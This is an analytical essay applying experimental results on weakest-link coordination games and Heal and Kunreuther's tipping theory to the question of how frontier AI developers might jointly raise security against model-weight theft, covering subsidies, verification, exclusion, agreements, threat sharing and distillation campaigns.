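The standard experiment comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). Each player picks a number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. A player gets 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number picked in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone picks 7, each gets $1.30, and if everyone picks 1, each gets 70 cents. A player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 gets 10 cents.

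In seven sessions with 14 to 16 players, the lowest number chosen was 1 in every round after the third. Brandts and Cooper (2004) note in *A Change Would Do You Good* that 72% of the players were choosing 1 by the tenth round. Pairs who stayed together did much better, and 12 of the 14 pairs reached 7.

Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* combines these results with those of later experiments on similar games. The first four columns below show groups' results in the fifth round. The last column shows how confident a player must be that each other player will choose 7 for 7 to be a better choice than 1, assuming the others choose independently between 7 and 1 and the payoffs are the ones above.

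| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 | Confidence needed in each other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% | 71% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 91% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |

Players usually start out hopeful. *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (Riedl, Rohde and Strobel, 2011) reports a 30-round experiment in which 64% of players in groups of eight chose 7 in the first round. But if each player independently has a 64% chance of choosing 7, all eight will do so only 3% of the time. A single low choice then gives the others a reason to choose lower numbers too. By the last few rounds, only about 30% were choosing 7.

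Three of those eight groups still got everyone to 7 for part of the session, which is better than one would expect from the table. Players could look up what everyone had chosen in earlier rounds, which may have helped. But Riedl and colleagues cite evidence that even pairs can fail if effort is expensive or if players keep changing partners.

A player who picks 1 when the others are at 7 lowers their own payoff along with everyone else's, so none of this is free-riding. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments confirmed the theory of free-riding most strongly when players moved in turn. When players chose at the same time, they made only partial progress towards the best outcome. This fits Varian's argument that visible first moves remove the fear of wasted effort.

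### Random losses

Players in the games above know exactly what each combination of choices will pay. Companies deciding how much to spend on security don't, because whether a company is robbed depends partly on luck as well as on how careful it is.

Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian analysis of deterministic and stochastic prisoner's dilemma games*, isolated the effect of chance. They had 520 people play in pairs for ten rounds at a time, with protection costing 12 units of play money a round. In the version without chance, each player lost 10 if only one was protected and 16 if neither was, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. In the random versions, an unprotected player had a fixed chance of causing a loss to both players. The researchers made the rarer losses larger, so the average costs stayed about the same.

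| Chance that an unprotected player causes a loss | Size of the loss | How often players bought protection |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10 or 16 | 57% |
| 60% | 19 | 41% |
| 40% | 25 | 31% |
| 20% | 50 | 26% |

People bought protection less than half as often when losses were rare as when they were certain. One reason is that they reacted to luck as well as to their partners. A player who had skipped protection while the partner bought it was less likely to buy it in the next round if no loss had occurred. Seeing the partner's choices didn't lead players to buy protection more often. They bought it 31% of the time when they could see those choices and 35% when they often had to guess.

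The yearly chance of theft at a developer could well be below 20%, and the trend suggests even less protection at such low probabilities. But the losses in this experiment were small compared with the 300 units each player started with, and people may be more cautious about a rare loss that could ruin them.

Shafran (2010), in *Interdependent security experiments*, studied a coordination problem with random losses. Groups of seven played for 15 rounds, and each player received 30 cents a round but might lose 24 of them. Protection cost 4 cents a round. It lowered a player's risk of loss from 40% to 38% if nobody else had it, and from 28% to 8% if all six others did. On average, protection was worth buying only if at least five of the other six players also bought it. Players would have averaged 24.1 cents a round if everyone bought protection and 20.4 cents if nobody did.

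Groups reached one of these two equilibria in only about 3% of rounds, including the versions with subsidies. Mostly, some players paid and others didn't, and their choices showed no sign of stabilizing. Unprotected players were about 9 percentage points more likely to buy protection after a loss. They were not detectably more likely to buy it when it would have been the best reply to the others' last choices. When Shafran made protection free but less effective, keeping average payoffs the same, groups reached an equilibrium in 10% of rounds.

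Chance therefore seems to change how groups fail. In van Huyck's game, nearly everyone ended up choosing the lowest effort level, and so at least stopped wasting effort. In Shafran's game, some players kept paying for protection even though too few others had bought it to make it worth the cost.

Hess, Holt and Smith (2007), in *Coordination of strategic responses to security threats*, also found that coordination often failed when players decided at the same time. It improved when the players themselves chose the order of moves. Players also coordinated more often when their own investment could prevent the largest single threat to them. This supports the earlier point that a developer with a lot of its own to lose is less likely to wait for its rivals.

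### Talking and paying

Communication helps very small groups, but Riedl and colleagues describe the results for somewhat larger ones as mixed. A manager may help players coordinate better than they can by themselves. In Brandts and Cooper's *It's What You Say Not What You Pay* (2005), a manager could send messages to employees or raise their pay for coordinating. Groups invariably fell into coordination failure without any intervention, and messages worked better than higher pay.

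Money can still get a stuck group moving. In their earlier bonus experiments, Brandts and Cooper used groups of four over 30 rounds. Players chose an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, paid 5 units of play money for each unit of it, and received a bonus for each unit of the group's lowest effort. With a bonus of 6, groups typically ended up at the bottom. A player who goes from 0 to 10 risks 50 to gain 10, and so needs to be 94% sure of each of the other three. With a bonus of 14 the possible gain is 90, and 71% is enough. (Brandts (2009), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, gives 76%, but the payoffs listed there imply 71%.)

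Raising the bonus after ten rounds improved coordination, and small increases worked as well as large ones. Effort mostly stayed up when the bonus later fell. Restarting the game without raising the bonus did not have the same effect. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase worked mainly as a signal for everyone to move together. If the same is true of companies, a modest temporary subsidy for a large security measure might be enough, provided they all heard about it at once and all wanted the better outcome.

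Shafran compared two subsidies that cost about the same. Halving the price of protection for everyone raised the share of players who bought it by about 26 percentage points. Giving free protection to two of the seven players raised the share among the other five by only 6 to 9 points, which may have been chance. At half price, a player needed only three of the six others to buy protection, down from five. When two players got it free, each of the remaining five still needed three of the other four to buy it.

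### Growing a group

To avoid the size problem, Weber started with two players and added the rest, almost always one at a time. Each payoff was 40 cents lower than in van Huyck's experiment. In all five groups that started with 12 players, the lowest choice fell to 1. In nine other sessions, a pair played alone for several rounds before the group grew to 12, and newcomers could see the group's lowest choice in every earlier round. When these groups first reached 12, three had a lowest choice of 7, three had one between 3 and 5, and three had 1.

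Letting newcomers see the history was essential. In three further sessions where they couldn't, the lowest choice was 1 by the time the group had eight members.

This suggests that a high standard can survive new entrants if they join slowly and know what the existing members have done. The finding is less helpful for companies that already exist, and Weber says the results do not show how a large group stuck at a low level could recover. In a related experiment, Weber let four players decide how fast to grow their groups, and all four grew them too quickly at first. Two started again more slowly and reached 12 members at levels of 6 and 7.

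### Choosing partners

The largest improvement came from letting players refuse to deal with one another. Riedl and colleagues kept van Huyck's payoffs but let players choose their partners each round, by mutual agreement. Only partners' choices counted towards the lowest number, and a player with fewer partners earned proportionally less.

When participants could choose their partners, nine of ten groups of eight settled at 7 within ten rounds, and nearly everyone dealt with everyone else. Groups of 24 did just as well, with at least 98.6% of members choosing 7 from the ninth round until the last. In groups of 24 without partner choice, the lowest choice was 1 throughout.

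In the groups of eight, when a player's lowest-effort partner also put in less effort than the player did, the player dropped that partner 38.5% of the time. Players almost never dropped someone whose effort was at least as high as their own. About 72% of the lowest-effort players who lost a partner then raised their effort. Dropping partners cost the player doing so money in the short run roughly half the time, so people were willing to pay to enforce the standard.

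In Yang, Xu and colleagues' *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation* (2017), players could leave groups and merge them, and larger groups had an advantage. Most communities ended up with large groups that coordinated at efficient levels.

Excluding a careless partner would protect AI developers less than it protects players in the laboratory, where exclusion ends the harm that partner can do. A developer can stop sharing a supplier or a building with a careless rival, but a thief can still steal the rival's model and use it against everyone. Exclusion would work only as a penalty, and only if the rival lost something it valued, such as access to shared security tools or reports about attackers.

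### Half a dozen companies

None of the ten laboratory groups of six had a lowest choice above 3 by the fifth round, so having only six companies may not make coordination easy. If only the three leading developers matter, the results for groups of three are more encouraging, though the lowest choice still fell to 1 in more than a third of those groups.

AI companies have some advantages over student players. Riedl and colleagues cite an experiment in which groups of five did better when teams, rather than individuals, made each decision. Companies also face private losses, while van Huyck's players gained nothing from effort above the group's minimum. This probably helps explain why no leading developer is known to have let its security fall to the bottom of RAND's scale.

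Companies deal with one another repeatedly, and repetition helped the fixed pairs. But Weber notes that repetition alone is not enough for large groups to coordinate well. A laboratory round also takes minutes, while a major security programme can take years, so a company that moves first may have to bear the cost for a long time before it learns whether anyone has followed.

In Brandts and Cooper's *Observability and Overcoming Coordination Failure in Organizations* (2004), groups of four escaped from a low level of effort more easily when they could see everyone's effort than when they saw only the lowest. Slower players tended to follow those who had already raised their effort, and the leaders could see others following. AI companies mostly can't see each other's security levels, and they would learn even less from a theft than players learned from seeing the lowest effort, since a well-protected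 company can be unlucky. In the same experiment, though, seeing everyone's effort did little to stop successful groups from falling back to lower effort, and visibility did not increase protection in the random prisoner's dilemma.

Rivalry also makes coordination harder. Students in the experiments have identical payoffs, so they all prefer the same outcome, and they lose nothing when another player does well. A developer may gain customers when a rival's security is breached, and a company with less to lose may not want the same level of security as the others. Students failed to coordinate even without these conflicts, so rival developers seem unlikely to coordinate by watching one another.

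Players in experiments can also learn from small losses and try again. Shafran's players had 15 rounds, and a bad round cost them 24 cents. But the first theft of a frontier model could do lasting damage before any AI company improved its defences. If the thief kept the theft secret, the companies wouldn't know they had to react, and they might take another year without a known theft as a sign that their protection was good enough.

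## Can a few developers bring the rest up to a higher level of security?

Students in weakest-link games rarely escaped a bad outcome just by watching one another. But if each company's improvement makes security more worthwhile for the others, a few companies could improve first and lead the rest to follow out of self-interest. This is called tipping, and Heal and Kunreuther have written a series of papers on when it can happen.

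### How tipping works

Heal and Kunreuther consider parties that pose different levels of danger to others. In one of their examples, three companies share a computer network, and an infection costs a company 1,000. Two of the companies each have a 10% chance of catching a virus and passing it on to the others, while the third has a 50% chance of infecting the others. Protection costs each of the first two companies 85 but is worth only 45 to them if nobody else has it, because another company will probably infect them anyway. If the third company protects itself, protection becomes worth 90 to each of the first two, so both buy it. If only one of the first two protects itself, protection becomes worth just 50 to the other, which is still less than it costs.

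(There is also an airline version, in which the value rises from 71.25 to 90. The second figure should be 95 on the paper's own assumptions, but either is above 85.)

Tipping can also happen in steps, which is called a cascade. If protection costs one of the two companies 95 instead of 85, that company doesn't follow the third right away. The other one does, and then nobody is left to infect the last company, so protection is worth 100 to it and it buys protection too.

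A critical coalition is a group whose members, by all protecting themselves, lead everyone else to do the same. In this example the third company is a critical coalition on its own. Heal and Kunreuther find that when each party endangers all the others equally, the smallest critical coalition consists of the parties that do the most harm while unprotected. But any party that would refuse protection even if everyone else had it must also be in the coalition, however little harm it does.

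An example in Heal and Kunreuther (2010) shows how much one reluctant party can matter. Ten parties can each switch to a new behaviour, and a party that switches gets 1 for every other party that has switched. Party 1 gets 0.91 if it doesn't switch, party 2 gets 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for party 10. If party 10 switches, party 1 follows, then party 2, until all ten have switched. No other party can start this chain by switching. But party 10 ends up with 9 instead of 9.1, so someone would have to pay or force it to switch. If it later switches back, party 9 does better by switching back too, then party 8, and so on until none remain.

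Tipping depends on a property called increasing differences, which means that a party gains more from switching whenever another party switches. Heal and Kunreuther (2006), in *Supermodularity and Tipping*, prove that this property guarantees that a tipping group exists if nobody switching and everybody switching are both equilibria. Each party would lose by switching alone but gain by switching last, so as the others switch one by one, its loss must turn into a gain at some point. The proof doesn't guarantee that the group is small, and in the worst case it includes every party but one.

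### Three developers out of five

In the earlier example of five developers, each had a 20% risk of theft, a private loss of 10 if its own model was stolen, and a loss of 40 if anyone's was. Suppose complete protection costs 8. The table shows each developer's expected cost, including protection.

| Developers protected | Cost to each protected developer | Cost to each unprotected developer | What protection is worth to the next developer |
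|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 28.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 31.6 | 25.6 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 27.5 | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 8.0 | | |

If three developers adopted protection, the other two would follow, because protection would then be worth 8.4 to the fourth and 10 to the fifth. The three would gain by acting together even if nobody followed, since each one's expected cost would fall from 28.9 to 22.4. If a developer adopted protection alone, its expected cost would rise to 31.6.

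*Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest critical coalition is also the cheapest. If the developers are identical, an outside funder could bring in the first three one at a time by paying each the difference between the price of protection and what it is worth to that developer. These payments are 2.7, 1.9 and 0.9, a total of 5.5, compared with 40 for buying protection for all five. The last two then need no subsidy, so paying a fourth developer would waste money.

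Tipping can be even cheaper when the developers' costs differ. If protection costs the five developers 5.5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, paying the first just over 0.2 leads it to invest in protection, and the others then follow one after another.

If protection costs 12, no coalition can tip the other developers into protecting themselves, because protection is worth only 10 to a developer even when all its rivals are protected. All five would still be much better off if they were all protected, with a cost of 12 each instead of 28.9. But any developer could then save 2 by dropping out, so they would need a binding agreement, a penalty or a lasting subsidy.

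Even at a cost of 8, the coalition of three is barely large enough. If protection cuts the risk of theft to 1% instead of zero, it is worth only 7.8 to the fourth developer, so four would have to move first. If the risk without protection is 3% instead of 20%, protection is worth 1.36 to a developer whose rivals are unprotected and 1.50 to one whose rivals are all protected. A coalition could then change the outcome only if the cost were between those two values. Tipping is therefore most useful when developers think their rivals are quite likely to suffer a theft.

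Heal and Kunreuther note that tipping is easier when attackers choose the softest target. In the earlier example of a thief with one attempt a year, a security improvement was worth $80 million to the first developer to adopt it, $100 million to the second and $133 million to the third. If it cost $120 million, two developers that adopted it could tip the other three into doing the same.

### Why rivals need to see the protection

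A developer can respond to its rivals' protection only if it knows they are protected. Suppose three of the five developers say they are protected, and the fourth knows that the fifth is not. At a price of 8, the fourth should buy protection only if it is about 90% sure of each claim. Companies that mostly keep their security levels private will struggle to give their rivals that much confidence.

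If developers could see one another's protection and trust it to last, they might not need a coalition. If two were already protected, the third would know that buying protection would lead the last two to buy it too. It would buy, because the price of 8 is less than the 21.5 it expects to lose if it does nothing. The second developer, and then the first, could reason the same way.

In Barbieri and Malueg's model, a party makes less effort when it is unsure of its partner's costs. A party with a cost of 0.1 would choose an effort of 0.9 if it were sure its partner would match it, 0.68 if it knew only that its partner's cost was probably low, and 0.44 if its partner's cost were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

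Vague reassurances fail in the model because every party wants its costs to sound low so that its partner will do more. If the parties give exact figures instead, they settle on the level of security that suits whoever has the highest cost, and nobody gains by lying.

An AI company that can't safely publish such details could let an outside inspector look at everything and publish only the security level reached. A verified statement that a company meets SL4 could persuade its rivals despite being vague, because they wouldn't have to take the company's word for it. Kunreuther and Heal suggest combining private inspections with insurance to enforce safety rules on firms. For AI developers, the inspectors would need real access, since Anthropic has already objected to ratings made without it.

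Publishing every company's security level would also show thieves which one to attack, and they might do so before it had time to improve. Certifying companies as they reach a high level would be a bit safer, though people could still guess that those without a certificate may be less secure.

### Helping a weaker rival

Sometimes the weakest developer has to be in the coalition. Suppose one of the five has a 50% risk of theft, and protection costs it 30 because its systems are hard to secure. Protection is worth at most 25 to that developer, so it won't buy. While it stays unprotected, protection is worth at most 6 to each of the others, so they won't pay 8 for it either. A payment of just over 5 would persuade the weakest developer to buy protection once the others had agreed to protect themselves. Each of the other four would contribute about 1.3 and save about 26.

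The theory of helping the weakest party comes mainly from Simon Vicary and Todd Sandler. *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) sets out their model and tests it. For example, two parties might have budgets of 75 and 15, and each might want to spend half on a shared good. The poorer one would then spend only 7.5, which limits the level for both. If the richer one gives it 15, each spends 15 on the shared good, and both are better off. In this version of the model, the richer party gains by helping whenever the poorer one has less than a third of their combined budget.

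In the experiment by Lei and colleagues, it mattered whether help came as money or as direct spending on the recipient's protection, though in the simplest theory it often doesn't. Students played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds, with a combined budget of 10 per round. When the budgets were 6.25 and 3.75, gifts of money led to more of the shared good. When they were 8.25 and 1.75, direct contributions worked better. Given both options, the richer players preferred direct contributions even when this was not in their interest.

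Rival companies have an extra reason to prefer giving direct help over cash. A developer that received cash for security could spend the money it saved on training a better model, whereas a security tool or a team of engineers is harder to turn into a competitive advantage. But direct help can still free up money for training, and it can reveal how the donor protects itself. If every developer uses the same tool, a flaw in it could expose them all at once.

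Making protection cheaper may not be enough to raise everyone's security. Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest-link” public goods*, find that lower expected costs for even one party benefit everyone, but that sharing technology can be useless when parties don't know each other's costs. If they hold back because one of them might have a very high cost, a tool that lowers costs only in typical cases won't reassure them.

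No frontier developer is publicly known to have paid for a rival's security. The closest recent case is when Irregular repaired its test environments, which helped all its customers, although none of them had set out to help a competitor.

### Refusing to do business

Kunreuther and Heal suggest that an airline association could require its members to screen bags and let them refuse bags from airlines that don't. Approval by the association might also attract passengers. Airlines that screen could instead publicly name the airlines whose passengers they won't accept. Either way, an airline that doesn't screen would lose business, so it would have more reason to start.

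Excluding a company should work best when it depends on the companies excluding it. AI developers compete with one another more than they trade, so they have more influence over shared suppliers than over each other. Meta stopped working with Mercor after Mercor's data breach, and Anthropic now requires testers of certain unreleased models to use sealed environments. If several large customers made the same demands, a supplier would find it hard to refuse, and every developer that used it would be safer.

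Exclusion is harder to enforce against a determined competitor. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes how Chinese developers use resellers and a grey market of proxies to get around American companies' geographic restrictions.

Competition law is another obstacle. Each company can usually choose its own suppliers, but US law may treat an agreement among competitors to shut out another company as an illegal boycott. A security standard written by the largest developers could also keep out smaller ones, intentionally or not. A standard from an independent body with published criteria would be easier to defend than a private agreement among the largest developers.

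### Agreements among developers

A formal agreement could get several developers to raise their security at the same time. Caparrós and Finus study which agreements would be stable, meaning that no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining. Without payments, agreements to raise a weakest-link good fail because they need the party that wants the lowest level to join, and that party would rather leave than provide more.

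With the right payments, at least one agreement that raises the level of security is always stable. In the earlier example, three developers had stakes of 20, 10 and 4, and an agreement among all three raised the chance of keeping the model safe from 0.75 to 0.91. The smallest developer will leave unless it receives about 0.4. The middle one won't contribute, because it could stay out and get about the same benefit from an agreement between the other two. The largest must therefore pay almost all of the 0.4. It would pay up to about 0.6, so the agreement is stable by a small margin.

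In the published version of the paper, Caparrós and Finus also find that the kinds of inequality that make an agreement stable tend to go with small gains from having one. So the agreements that developers could sign most easily might not improve security much.

The same has been true of many treaties. Arce and Sandler point to the Helsinki Protocol, which required European countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. On average, its signatories had made two-thirds of that cut before anyone drafted the treaty. Countries in similar positions signed, while the United Kingdom, whose situation was different, stayed out. An agreement among all AI developers to reach SL2 would probably change little, while an agreement on SL4 would demand much more of them.

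Even unenforceable promises may do some good. *All It Takes Is One* (2021) reports experiments in which a group had to reach a threshold without knowing exactly where it was. This uncertainty did the most damage under the weakest-link rule, and non-binding pledges also helped most there. Developers are in a similar position, since nobody knows how much security would stop a determined state. The closest thing to a pledge on record is probably Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' overall risk reduction if they all prove careful, but it depends on evidence that Anthropic may never get.

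### Sharing information about threats

The Frontier Model Forum lets developers cooperate without agreeing on a security level. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. If one company recognises an attack, the others can look for the same signs in their own systems.

Distillation campaigns show why it can be useful for developers to warn each other. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, Chinese developers deliberately spread their requests across several providers so that none of them sees the whole pattern. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say they copied from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. If a company blocks a suspicious group of accounts, the group may move to a rival, unless the company also tells the rival what to look for.

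OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July 2026, and it published its account on 30 September. Public reports help everyone, but faster private warnings would help more, since an attacker could try several other companies in three months. Some extraction methods are also hard for any developer to detect. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying other people's conversations with a model is harder to stop than direct attacks.

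Shared information can also change whether developers buy protection. If it lowered the price in the five-developer example from 8 to 5, each developer would buy protection whatever the others did, and they would not need a coalition. That is a large reduction, though, and threat reports do little to lower the cost of isolating a data centre.

Each company's reports of break-ins add to a shared pool of information, so each is tempted to free-ride by reading its rivals' reports without disclosing its own. A report may also reveal weaknesses or business plans, and competition law limits what rivals can tell one another. A government centre that collected reports and removed the companies' names could help. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion centre to pool information about such threats. But a company may be reluctant to report a breach to a government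 that could regulate or sue it.

### A common minimum standard

A required minimum would give developers a focal point, or an obvious level to aim for, like the legal standard of care that Varian considers. This is most useful when developers are willing to protect themselves but doubt that their rivals will.

In the five-developer example, a standard would need little enforcement if protection cost 8. Once everyone complied, a developer that dropped out would save 8 but lose 10. A penalty of just over 2.7 would get all five to start. If protection cost 12, the penalty would have to exceed 2 to keep all five protected and exceed 6.7 to get each one to start without relying on the others.

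A standard can also account for harm to outsiders by requiring protection that costs more than the developers would pay, even as a group.

OpenAI has called for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives and make monitoring easier. This combination makes sense here because developers could begin with the protection that is in their shared interest, while governments require the more expensive protection that mainly benefits others.

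### Developers outside the agreement

In the five-developer example, a partial agreement can hold if one developer never joins, but not if two never do. With one outsider, each of the other four has three protected rivals, so protection is worth 8.4 to it. With two outsiders, protection is worth only 7.1 to each of the remaining three, and they would rather drop out too.

Whether Chinese developers count as outsiders in this sense depends on their models. Published weights don't need to be stolen, and open-weight models are still months behind the best closed ones. A developer that has only such models can't leak frontier capabilities, even if its security is poor. Poor security would matter much more at a Chinese developer with an unpublished model close to the frontier, because a thief could steal that model however well American companies protected theirs.

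American developers might find it hard to tip Chinese ones into improving their security. Tipping works only if one group's protection makes protection more valuable to the other. A Chinese company may lose little if its own government steals an American model, and might even benefit, so better American security would not give it a reason to improve its own. Tipping is more promising where the thieves are criminals. If they found American companies too hard to rob, they might turn to Chinese ones, which would then have more reason to protect themselves.

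Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, propose looking for a group of countries that could tip the rest into cutting emissions, instead of negotiating a global agreement. For AI security, the first group could be the companies with the best models, today at least Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A theft from one of them would do the most harm, and their governments could help verify their security. These companies would be more likely to tip other American developers than Chinese ones, because they have more suppliers, customers and enemies in common with the American developers.

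Outside pressure could also backfire. Martindale reports that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models. Offering Chinese developers help against criminal hackers might be easier than threatening to exclude them, but American companies would be wary of showing a competitor how their own defences work.
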